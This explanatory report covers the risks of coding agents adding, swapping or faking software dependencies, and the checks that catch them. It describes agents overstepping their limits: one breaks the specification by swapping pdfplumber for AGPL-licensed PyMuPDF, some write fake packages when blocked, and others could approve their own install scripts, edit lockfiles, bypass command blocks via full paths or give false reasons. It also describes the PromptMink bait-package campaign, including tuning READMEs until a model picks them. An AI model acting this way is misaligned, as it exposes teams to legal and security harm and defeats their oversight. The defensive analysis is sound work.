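### What PyMuPDF could require of the invoice service

In the invoice project, the agent replaced pdfplumber with PyMuPDF, and the test passed. pdfplumber is under the MIT License, according to an Ecosyste.ms scan of its repository. PyMuPDF is available under either the AGPL, "free for open-source projects", or a commercial licence for proprietary applications, according to its PyPI page. Artifex, which maintains PyMuPDF, sells the commercial licence.

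The service is closed source and its customers use it over the web, which is the situation the AGPL was written to address. Artifex's *Understanding Licensing* allows the company's AGPL software in a server-based application only if the operator discloses the application's full source code to its users. Artifex's *A.1 Licensing*, a guide to the PDF engine inside PyMuPDF, extends this to the source code of every library the application relies on. A company willing to publish its own code might still be unable to comply, for instance because it uses a vendor's closed-source library.

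If the swap reaches customers, the company can publish the service's source code, buy a commercial licence, or go back to pdfplumber. Artifex tailors each commercial licence to the buyer. Under its standard models, buyers pay per copy, with a quarterly minimum fee, and usually have to report their distribution volume once a year.

Artifex earns money from companies that decide they can't comply with the AGPL, so it benefits from its strict reading of the licence. The AGPL's clause on network users refers to modified versions of a program, and a lawyer could argue that a service which only imports an unmodified library isn't one. The argument might succeed, but an unrequested import would still have put the company in a dispute with the copyright holder.

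The conflict would be easy to spot before deployment. pdfplumber's README, which Socket shows in its comparison of releases 0.11.7 and 0.11.8, lists the licences of competing libraries, including PyMuPDF's AGPL licence. It also lists two MIT-licensed table-extraction libraries, camelot and tabula-py. An agent that chose either would still violate the specification but would probably cause much less legal trouble.

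A copyleft program can also enter a project without changing the manifest. pdfplumber's `repair()` function for damaged files runs a separate program called Ghostscript, which Artifex offers on the same two kinds of terms as PyMuPDF. An agent faced with a damaged invoice might install Ghostscript on the server and call `repair()`, and the lockfile would not change. It is less clear whether running a separate program has the same legal effect as importing a library, but the team should at least know that the program is there.

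It is unclear how often agents cause licence conflicts. Singla and colleagues measured only the security consequences of the dependency changes they collected. Someone could look up those packages' licences in the registries, but this would reveal little about closed-source companies, because the changes all came from pull requests to public projects.

### Rewriting a library: the chardet dispute

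A dispute over chardet in March 2026 shows that code an agent writes instead of installing a library may still be subject to the library's licence.

Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006. He withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. Blanchard had long wanted a more permissive licence but saw no way to change it. He then rewrote chardet with Anthropic's Claude and released the rewrite as version 7.0.0 under the MIT License. It has the same package name and public functions as before, and the release notes call it a "drop-in replacement".

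Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim also argued that calling the work a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers knew the old code well. In a clean-room rewrite, the people who write the new code have never seen the original.

Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. According to Blanchard, the work began in an empty repository without access to the old source, and Claude had instructions not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. A comparison tool found almost no similarity between version 7.0 and earlier versions.

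Corbet gives several reasons to doubt that this settles the matter. Willison noticed that Claude read some of the LGPL source at one point, and Claude's training data surely included earlier versions of chardet. Low similarity also doesn't prove independence, since a translation of chardet into Lisp would look very different, but most people would agree that it was derived from the original.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, leaned toward Blanchard's position. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Fontana saw no basis so far for requiring version 7.0.0 to be under the LGPL. To Fontana's knowledge, nobody had identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one. This is a strong point, because copyright protects how code is written, not what it does. But Fontana added that the comment wasn't legal advice, and no court had ruled on the question.

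Tests can't resolve a dispute like this. Ronacher (2026), a programmer who admits to having wanted a different licence for chardet for years, writes that Blanchard gave the model only the library's interface and its test suite. If that is right, the tests served as the specification for the new code, so passing them doesn't show which licence applies.

Coding agents usually work under looser conditions than Blanchard describes. Suppose the agent on the invoice task installs PyMuPDF, sees how it finds tables, removes it and writes its own parser. The library's source code was on the machine, and the agent may have adapted parts of it. The AGPL could then cover the parser, even though neither the manifest nor the imports mention PyMuPDF. If the agent adapted code from pdfplumber instead, the team would only have to keep the MIT copyright notice, which an agent can easily leave out.

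A version change can also alter a project's licence terms. An agent that upgrades chardet from version 6 to 7 to fix a bug replaces LGPL code with MIT code whose licence the original author disputes.

### Upkeep

Somebody has to keep a package up to date for as long as the project uses it. That includes reading its release notes, installing security fixes and repairing code that a new version breaks. The work varies considerably from one library to another, as the two PDF libraries show. Artifex's *pymupdf 2.1* (2026) lists PyMuPDF's dependencies and past releases. For pdfplumber, Socket lists the dependencies and reproduces the changelog, and T2 Linux's *python-pdfplumber* gives the installed size:

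| | pdfplumber | PyMuPDF |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | AGPL or commercial |
| Maintained by | Individual developers | The company Artifex |
| Direct dependencies | 3 (version 0.11.8) | 8 (version 2.1) |
| Releases from July 2024 to June 2025 | 6 | 15 |
| Supported Python versions | README mentions tests on 3.8 to 3.11 | 3.11 to 3.15 |
| Size without dependencies | 0.19 MB installed (version 0.11.9) | 63 to 69 MB to download (version 2.2) |

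PyMuPDF needs eight packages, including NumPy and ONNX Runtime, which runs machine-learning models. None of them is among pdfplumber's three direct dependencies. If the agent switches to PyMuPDF and leaves pdfplumber in the manifest, the team has to keep both sets up to date.

Earlier versions of PyMuPDF had no mandatory Python dependencies, according to an older README on GitHub, and the software directory LinuxLinks still describes it that way. A team that chose PyMuPDF because it had no dependencies would now get eight more packages with an update. A coding agent whose model was trained on the older README could wrongly tell the user that it was adding only one package.

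More frequent releases can bring faster fixes, but they also leave users with more updates to check. Artifex published version 2.0 on 19 October 2026, version 2.1 two weeks later and version 2.2 in late November. The page for 2.2 includes a command for users whose installation broke when they upgraded.

pdfplumber has upkeep problems too. pdfminer.six's *pdfminer-six 20260107* warns of "limited maintainer availability" and advises people who want an issue resolved to submit the fix themselves. Because pdfplumber pins this package to one release, a fix in pdfminer.six reaches the invoice service only after pdfplumber's developers adopt it. Until March 2025, pdfplumber used a pdfminer.six release from December 2023, so its users waited about 15 months for anything that had changed in between.

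PyMuPDF could be easier to maintain for a team that has a commercial licence and already uses NumPy. The invoice team had no commercial licence and did not use NumPy. The agent compared the two libraries only on whether the test passed.

A package can also be abandoned, so that it gets no more fixes. The developers of PyPDF2, for example, now publish their library as pypdf. pip still installs the old package without an error, and an agent that learned PyPDF2 from old tutorials can write working code with it. The team may not notice until it needs a fix that exists only in pypdf.

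Adding a second library for the same job creates work even when both are in good condition. If half of the invoice service uses pdfplumber and half uses PyMuPDF, a developer may have to fix a problem with merged cells twice, in different ways. The developers may know only one of the libraries. The agent's reasons for choosing PyMuPDF are probably lost unless it recorded them in the code or the pull request.

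### The opposite cost: fragile code of one's own

A rule against new packages can push an agent to write code that the team would be better off not owning. PDF files are a good example because they vary so much. By release 0.11.7, pdfplumber's changelog had grown to 666 lines, many of them about problems that users had found in real documents. In releases from 2024 and 2025, the developers

- corrected the positions of objects on pages whose coordinates don't start at zero,
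- caught errors that malformed files had caused,
- let users continue past annotations with badly encoded text, and
- added a setting for table borders made of very short dashes.

An agent that writes its own parser for `invoice_017.pdf` will run into at most a few of these problems. The parser can pass the test but fail when a customer uploads a file from another accounting program. The team would then have to find and fix the fault without help from other users.

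Tools that look for known vulnerabilities also miss flaws in homemade code, because they match package names and versions against a public database. A parser that exists in only one project has no entry there, so the project looks safer after the agent removes a package, whether or not it is.

Singla and colleagues count both unnecessary packages and unnecessary rewrites as failures in DepDec-Bench, which sensibly avoids rewarding agents for one mistake while punishing the other. There is still little evidence on how fragile agents' own replacements are over time. Singla's separate study of replaced libraries, *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems*, didn't show whether the new code was easy to maintain.

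Whether a package is worth adding depends on how difficult the job is. Adding up a column doesn't justify one, but a maintained library is usually the better option for much harder jobs, such as reading arbitrary PDF files or verifying signatures.

### Each package gives its maintainers a way to run code

Anyone who can publish a new version of a package can run code on the machines that install or use it. This code can run during installation, before any tests. The agent's user therefore has to trust the maintainers of the new package and its dependencies, and is exposed to anyone who takes over their accounts.

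Suppose each of *n* packages has the same small, independent chance *p* of turning malicious within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ np

Replacing three dependencies with eight would then almost triple the risk. But real packages differ far more in *p* than projects differ in *n*. Many people examine NumPy, so they would probably notice a malicious release quickly. A week-old package from an unknown account may have had no readers, so it can add more risk than a dozen established packages.

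By this standard, PyMuPDF isn't especially worrying. A known company publishes it, and PyPI has verified that the files of version 2.2 come from that company's build system. The verification doesn't cover what the files do. PyPI also warns that it doesn't audit the packages it distributes, so it can't guarantee that any of them is safe.

### PromptMink

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a malicious package that entered a project through a commit co-authored by an AI model. ReversingLabs, the security company Pezo works for, calls the malware PromptMink. The attackers published packages for cryptocurrency developers, mostly on npm. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

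The attackers divided these packages into two layers. Packages in the first layer served as bait. They offered some working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, so anyone who read only their source code would have found nothing wrong. But their long dependency lists mixed popular packages such as axios with one or a few malicious packages from the second layer.

Keeping the malicious code in a separate package from the bait also made the campaign hard to stop. On 7 October 2025, npm removed the malicious package `@hash-validator/v2`. The attackers released `@validate-sdk/v2` the same day, with the same code and version number, and then updated the bait package `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to depend on it. The bait stayed on npm and kept whatever reputation it had gained.

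`@validate-sdk/v2` searches the project for configuration files, which often contain passwords and keys, and sends them to the attackers. It looks like a data-checking tool, with functions that appear to encode data and validate hashes. Later versions also copied entire projects and gave the attackers remote access to the victim's machine. From February 2026, the attackers hid the malicious code in a large executable file that people and models could not easily read.

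According to Pezo, this code runs when a program loads the package or calls its functions, not through an installation script, so the project's own test suite could trigger it. The tests could still pass if the functions returned plausible values, even while the package was sending out the developer's keys.

The victim project was openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program apparently built for a programming competition. On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to the project. The malicious package came along as a transitive dependency, so it would not have appeared as a new line in the manifest. Pezo says this gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but doesn't document a theft from this project.

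The commit is good evidence that a coding agent can take part in adding a malicious package, but not that the change was unrequested. The co-author line shows that the model contributed to the commit, but the developer may have named the package, approved it or left the choice to the agent. Pezo doesn't quote the prompt, which would settle this.

Pezo also suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' descriptions to appeal to coding agents. They published a great many READMEs, full of boasts about how well each package does its job. They evidently used a language model to write them, since one README still contained a question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit". Pezo found one user besides openpaw-graveyard, a bot that wrote on a forum for AI agents in January 2026 that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed to launch a cryptocurrency.

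Two cases are too few to support Pezo's claim that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people. A human developer who installed the bait in a private project would probably have left no public trace, whereas agents often sign their commits, which makes their installs easier to find. ReversingLabs also sells tools that check packages for coding agents, so it benefits if people believe agents are the main target. These points don't cast doubt on the malicious code itself, which Pezo describes in detail.

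Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, based on its targets and similarities in the attackers' servers and methods. The attribution matters little for unrequested changes, because the bait would have worked the same way for any attacker.

Unlike slopsquatting, PromptMink did not require a model to invent a package name. The package existed, had working functions and suited the task. An agent that checked the registry for `@solana-launchpad/sdk` would have found it, so the check would not have flagged a problem.

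### Don't human developers do the same?

People also install packages without reading their licences, choose abandoned libraries and fall for malicious ones. Attackers were deceiving developers long before coding agents existed, and Pezo accepts that the underlying problem is much the same. On this view, the problems described here come with dependencies in general, and it is unfair to blame agents for them.

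The objection is right about the consequences, since AGPL code creates the same obligations whoever imports it. But a person who replaces pdfplumber against the specification has also made an unrequested change, so the comparison doesn't excuse the agent. It mainly helps a team decide whether it needs different rules for agents and people.

The costs may differ between agents and people even if both choose dependencies equally well on average. A developer at the invoice company may know that a lawyer has to approve new licences, while an agent can account for this only if somebody wrote it down where the agent will read it. Many projects also use the same few models, so if a model tends to choose a bad package, the mistake can recur in thousands of projects, whereas individual developers' mistakes are more varied.

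Attackers can exploit this uniformity because, as Pezo notes, they can test their bait before publishing it. An attacker can give a widely used model the same task a hundred times, rewrite the README until the model picks the package, and expect similar results in other people's projects. They can't practise on a particular human developer in this way.

Agents may also have advantages, since they can read a licence or a list of transitive dependencies in seconds and don't skip checks out of boredom. A team that tells its agent to check every new package this way might get more consistent checks than busy developers provide.

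The existing data can't show which of these effects is larger, because agents and humans may have been working on different tasks in the pull requests that Singla and colleagues compared.

A fair comparison would give agents and professional developers the same tasks, repositories, written rules and time to read the rules. Researchers could set up a private registry with a suitable package, an abandoned one, one with an incompatible licence and a harmless imitation of a bait package. They would record which package each participant chose, whether the participant looked at its licence and dependencies, and whether the participant asked before breaking a rule. Each agent would need many runs to show how often it repeats a mistake.

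To test Pezo's claim about bait, the researchers could randomly assign participants to see either a plain README for the harmless imitation or a boastful one like those in the PromptMink packages. If the boastful version attracted agents much more than people, that would be good evidence that attackers can target agents specifically. If agents and people responded alike, PromptMink would look more like an ordinary attack on developers that happened to affect an agent.

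Evidence would also have to come from ordinary projects, because people may behave differently in an experiment when they know they are being watched. Companies could compare dependency changes made by agents and by people on similar tickets, counting how many were rejected in review, how many later caused a licence problem, and how many the team removed within a year. They would need to record whether an agent or a person chose each package, because a commit's co-author line doesn't show this.

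## Checks that catch each kind of change

A team can check an agent's dependencies while the model writes a package name, before and during installation, and when someone reviews the result. Prompt rules and a way for the agent to escalate can make unrequested changes less common, but unlike most of the checks below, they depend on the model following instructions.

### While the model writes the name

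PyPI's package names form a finite list, so a program can prevent a model from writing a name that isn't on it. The system in *PackMonitor* does this for `pip install` commands.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. PackMonitor changes the scores as follows:

1. A parser follows the output and does nothing until the model writes `pip install` inside a code block.
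2. For each possible next token, the program checks whether the name so far plus that token is the beginning of at least one listed name.
3. If it isn't, the program sets the token's score to −∞.
4. The program allows a space or line break, which ends the name, only if the name is complete and on the list.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and ℓ(v) is the score of token v, the probability of v becomes

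p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), summed over all u in *A*

and every token outside *A* has probability zero. Suppose the list contained only pdfplumber, pdfminer.six and pypdf. After `pip install pdf`, the model could continue with `plumber` or `miner` but not with `reader`. It also couldn't stop there, because `pdf` isn't on the list.

The real list had 706,618 names. Converting a list of about that size into a searchable form takes 4.4 seconds, so the program does this once and then loads a saved copy in less than a tenth of a second.

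In tests on five small models from 2023 and 2024, 1.8% to 11.6% of answers contained an invented package without PackMonitor, and none did with it. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with PackMonitor. The paper reports a delay of at most 0.3 seconds, but the delay it measured for CodeLlama was 0.58 seconds.

Retraining was less effective and did more harm. It reduced DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66% on another set of prompts, but the model's score on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, because HumanEval tasks involve writing short functions and PackMonitor restricts only install commands.

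The rate is zero by design because the model can't write an unlisted name. But a listed package may still be the wrong one. A model that has already written `invoice` must finish with a listed name that starts that way, whether or not the package reads invoices. The list also includes any invented name that an attacker has registered.

PackMonitor doesn't check import lines or manifests, and the researchers haven't tested it in coding agents. It also needs the model's token scores, which users of commercial agents generally can't access, so the provider would have to build the check in.

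### Looking the package up in the registry

A simpler check looks for the package in the registry before the agent installs it. This catches invented names that nobody has registered, but it accepts wrong packages and rejects some correct ones.

In September 2026, the developer Tim Schipper looked up four names that Raj and Sahu's detector had flagged (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and `haystack`) and found all of them on PyPI. The `tabula` package there formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. He also checked the 34 package names that agents on one computer had proposed installing in August. The only name missing from the registries was his own unpublished package, so the check's one alarm was false.

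Existence checks may rarely find anything in routine work. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* examined 1,134 programs that six models wrote for ordinary tasks. After the researchers accounted for import names that differ from package names, every imported package existed. The tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, which may explain why this result is much better than the rates Churilov measured.

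To catch bad packages that do exist, a program can check their registry records. The same study flagged packages that had been on PyPI for less than 180 days and had a single release, no named author or hardly any description. In the full set of 1,734 programs, which included prompts about obscure or invented libraries, these rules added ten flags, all for two young packages that nobody has shown to be malicious. Counting these flags as false alarms lowers the share of correct flags from 95.6% to 91.5%.

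Raj and Sahu combined both kinds of check in August 2026. Their program first looks up a package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier trained on known real and invented packages evaluates it using ten features, such as its number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. After retries, some by a larger model, 76% of the 300 prompts produced code with no flagged packages.

Many of the flags were probably false alarms, because the program treated correct import names such as `PIL` as suspicious packages. It has a table that links import names to their packages, but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the import name. This rule stops an attacker from getting a package approved by registering it under a well-known import name. Because of the rule, the program also flags code that correctly imports Pillow, since the long-dormant `pil` package is still on PyPI.

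Maintainer counts and GitHub links provide 82% of the classifier's information, and a one-line rule based on these two features did just as well. An attacker could easily add a GitHub link. Raj and Sahu also warn that the classifier wrongly flags new, legitimate packages, sometimes for months.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Package managers can refuse releases that are only a few hours or days old, which gives others time to discover malware. Several added or strengthened this feature in 2026:

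- **pip** 26.0, released on 30 January, introduced an option to ignore files uploaded after a given date, as Richard Si's *What's new in pip 26.0* (2026) describes. Since version 26.1 in April, users can also give the limit in days.
- **npm** has had a similar setting since February, but it is off by default, according to the technology blogger Robert.
- **pnpm**, another installer for JavaScript packages, has had a one-day minimum by default since version 11, which came out on 28 April.

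pnpm's default is weaker than it sounds. According to the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if pnpm selects a release that is too new, it adds the release to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. A team has to turn on strict mode to prevent this. The list of exceptions is in a project file, so a reviewer can at least see the addition.

The best evidence for waiting before installing a new release concerns attacks on established packages. In William Woodruff's analysis of ten such attacks, cited by InfoQ (2026), a seven-day wait would have protected users from eight. Many people use these packages, so somebody notices a bad release quickly. A malicious package under an invented name has few users and may go unnoticed for much longer. Most of the later PhantomRaven packages were still on npm weeks or months after publication, and a seven-day wait would have let them through by then.

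The right waiting period is uncertain. pnpm uses one day, while the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* sets three days in its example for the installer Yarn. According to a talk listed by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, nobody had based the limit on a systematic analysis of evidence. The speakers planned to estimate suitable limits from records of past malware.

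An age limit can also cause version changes. The installer may choose an older release with a known vulnerability because the release that fixes it is too new. npm 12 warns users when the limit blocks a security fix, and it lets them exempt individual packages.

Agents may also misread the resulting errors. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* reproduces npm's message that no matching version was found before a certain date and that the requested version probably doesn't exist. An agent that overlooks the date could change the version or switch to another library, when it only had to wait or ask for an exemption.

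### Approved lists and private registries

A company can also limit its agents to approved packages by running a private registry that contains only those packages and blocking access to public registries. An agent that tries to install PyMuPDF, an unknown package or an invented name then gets an error. If the registry carries only certain versions, it also limits version changes. The private registry has to replace PyPI, because an installer that searches both may fetch an unapproved package from PyPI.

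A private registry that supplies only approved packages is the strongest protection against additions, but it has two weaknesses. An agent can still replace one approved package with another. For instance, if the company has approved PyMuPDF for a different product, the registry will also supply it to the invoice service. An agent that can't install a package may also write a fake, as Matter's agents did, so a company that blocks packages should forbid fakes and give the agent a way to request approval.

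### What happens during installation

npm used to run a package's installation scripts automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it has blocked these scripts unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses. The new defaults would have stopped PhantomRaven, which relied on both a web address and an installation script, but not PromptMink, whose code ran when a program loaded the package.

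Developers approve trusted scripts with `npm approve-scripts` (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). An agent with command-line access could also run it, so the team should leave approval to a person.

npm can also refuse to install packages from local folders and files, using options that GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes. This blocks one way of installing a fake package, but an agent can still copy the fake directly into the folder where Node.js looks for packages.

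Installing only from a lockfile helps guard against version changes. `npm ci` installs exactly the versions in the lockfile and stops if the lockfile and `package.json` don't match. Since version 26.1, pip has had experimental support for installing from a `pylock.toml` lockfile, according to PyPA's *Announcement*.

Lockfiles usually also record each package file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. If someone replaces the file, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and the installer can reject the file. With `--require-hashes`, pip also rejects any package without a recorded hash.

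None of this helps if the agent edits the lockfile, because the agent's new package or version then becomes the approved one. Even a malicious file will match its recorded hash. The team can deny the agent write access to the lockfile or have a person approve each change to it.

### Rebuilding the project on a clean machine

After the agent has finished, an automated job can copy only the repository to an empty machine, install the packages from the lockfile and run the tests. In the invoice project, this exposes

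- a package that the agent installed by hand but never declared,
- a fake pdfplumber among the packages on the agent's own machine, and
- an import of an invented package, unless the code makes the import optional.

The new machine needs access to the company's internal server, or the real package will be missing there too. Copying the agent's whole environment isn't enough, because any fake package would be copied too.

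A fake inside the repository can survive the rebuild, because Python may load it instead of the real package. The job can detect this by running the following command from the project's main folder:

```
python -c "import pdfplumber; print(pdfplumber.__file__)"
```

The path it prints should lead to the installed packages, not to the repository. An agent could also insert a fake through a test configuration file, so a reviewer should read any changes to the test setup.

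A program can find optional imports of invented packages by comparing every import line with the manifest. It needs a reliable table of import names, or it will produce the same kind of false alarms as Raj and Sahu's detector.

### Reviewing the manifest, lockfile and licences

A reviewer can see most additions and version changes in the manifest and lockfile. The team can require the agent to give a reason for each changed entry, for example:

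| Package | Before | After | Reason the agent gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF | none | 2.1 | pdfplumber split an amount on the sample invoice |
| pdfplumber | 0.11.8 | removed | No longer used |
| NumPy | none | 2.x | PyMuPDF needs it |

The first line shows that the agent broke the specification. The reasons also make it easier to spot accidental changes, such as a new Pillow version that has nothing to do with the task. The agent may give a false reason, so the reviewer should check the reason against the code.

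A program should prepare this table, because lockfiles are too long to read. Willison (2026) had pip write a lockfile for two packages and their dependencies, and it came to 519 lines.

A licence scanner compares the licence of every package in the lockfile with a list of permitted licences. It would flag PyMuPDF's AGPL licence, even if PyMuPDF were only a transitive dependency, but not a switch from pdfplumber to camelot, because both have the MIT licence. Scanners that rely on package records also miss separate programs, such as Ghostscript, and code that an agent copied from a library.

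### Turning repository rules into programs

Some rules in `AGENTS.md` are precise enough for a program to enforce. ContextCov, the system that Sharma built, uses language models to write the programs. The first model turns each rule into a complete statement, using the headings above it. "Use SQLAlchemy" under the headings "Backend" and "Database", for instance, becomes a rule for database code in the backend. Another model then writes a check suited to the type of rule:

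- **Commands.** ContextCov places a small program in front of tools such as npm and pip. When the agent runs a forbidden command, the program blocks it and names the rule.
- **Source code.** ContextCov analyses the code's structure to find forbidden patterns.
- **Project structure.** It maps which modules import which others and looks for forbidden connections.

For rules that require judgement, a model reviews the code and can only issue warnings. Developers can read and edit the generated checks.

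In Sharma's 300 bug-fixing tasks, feedback from ContextCov raised the share of patches without a detected violation from 67.0% to 88.3%. When the feedback came from another language model that reviewed the patches, the share was only 50.3%. All the remaining violations under ContextCov concerned source code, not commands or project structure.

Agents with ContextCov also fixed more bugs (57.3%, compared with 53.0% without it), but they took longer, averaging 422 seconds per task instead of 328.

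The compliance figures probably overstate ContextCov's benefit, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and then scored its patches. A model, rather than the projects' developers, compiled the rules from existing documentation and settings. People examined 384 alleged violations in the projects' existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them, so about one in six was a false alarm.

Sharma deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks npm and two other installers throughout the project. This prevents some violations but will also block legitimate commands. ContextCov isn't meant to stop an agent that tries to get around it, and an agent could probably avoid the block on `pip` by running the real program by its full path.

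In the invoice project, a check for the instruction "read PDFs with pdfplumber" could require `invoices.py` to import pdfplumber and no other known PDF library. This would catch the swap to PyMuPDF, even if the company had approved both packages.

### When the agent writes its own replacement

Suppose the agent leaves `import pdfplumber` in place but extracts the table with a parser it wrote itself. It hasn't installed any packages, so there is nothing for the registry checks to examine. The manifest, lockfile and licences stay the same, the project builds on a clean machine, and the import satisfies the rule.

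A team can test for this by disabling the library and confirming that the function then fails:

```python
import pdfplumber
import pytest
from invoices import extract_total

def test_total_needs_pdfplumber(monkeypatch):
    def disabled(*args, **kwargs):
        raise RuntimeError("pdfplumber is disabled")

    monkeypatch.setattr(pdfplumber, "open", disabled)
    with pytest.raises(RuntimeError):
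        extract_total("samples/invoice_017.pdf")
```

If `extract_total()` still returns a total when pdfplumber is unavailable, the agent's code doesn't need the library. Ma and colleagues used the same method to confirm that library functions were unused. But this check would miss code that opens the file with pdfplumber, ignores the result and uses its own parser.

Someone therefore has to compare the code with the specification. For the invoice task, the reviewer can trace the total back through the code to check whether its rows come from `extract_table()`. Another model could review the code first, but the model reviewer in Sharma's experiment performed poorly, which is a reason not to rely on a model alone.

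The reviewer also has to catch swaps between approved packages when no rule specifies which one to use for a task. A list of approved packages shows that PyMuPDF is acceptable somewhere in the company, but only the specification shows that the invoice service should use pdfplumber.

The table shows which changes each check can catch. "Own code" means that the agent wrote its own version of a library's functions.

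| Check | Substitution | Addition | Version change | Fabrication | Invented import |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted writing of names | No | No, unless the list contains only approved packages | No | No | In install commands, until someone registers the name |
| Existence check | No | No | No | No | Until someone registers the name |
| Classifier on registry data | Suspicious packages only | Suspicious packages only | No | No | Some registered names |
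| Minimum age | New releases only | New releases only | New releases only | No | Recently registered names only |
| Approved list or private registry | Unapproved packages, but not own code | Unapproved packages | Unapproved versions, if the list covers versions | No | Yes, when the agent tries to install it |
| Clean rebuild from the lockfile | Undeclared packages, but not own code | Undeclared packages | Undeclared versions, if the tests fail without them | Fakes outside the repository | Unless the import is optional |
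| Manifest and lockfile review | Changed packages, but not own code | Declared packages | Declared versions | Rarely | If the agent declared it |
| Licence scan | Forbidden licences only | Forbidden licences only | If the licence changed | No | No |
| Repository rules as programs | Libraries that a rule covers, but rarely own code | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it | If a rule covers it |
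| Comparison of code and specification | Yes, including own code | Yes | If the reviewer also checks the lockfile | If the reviewer also checks where the package comes from | If the reviewer also checks the registry |
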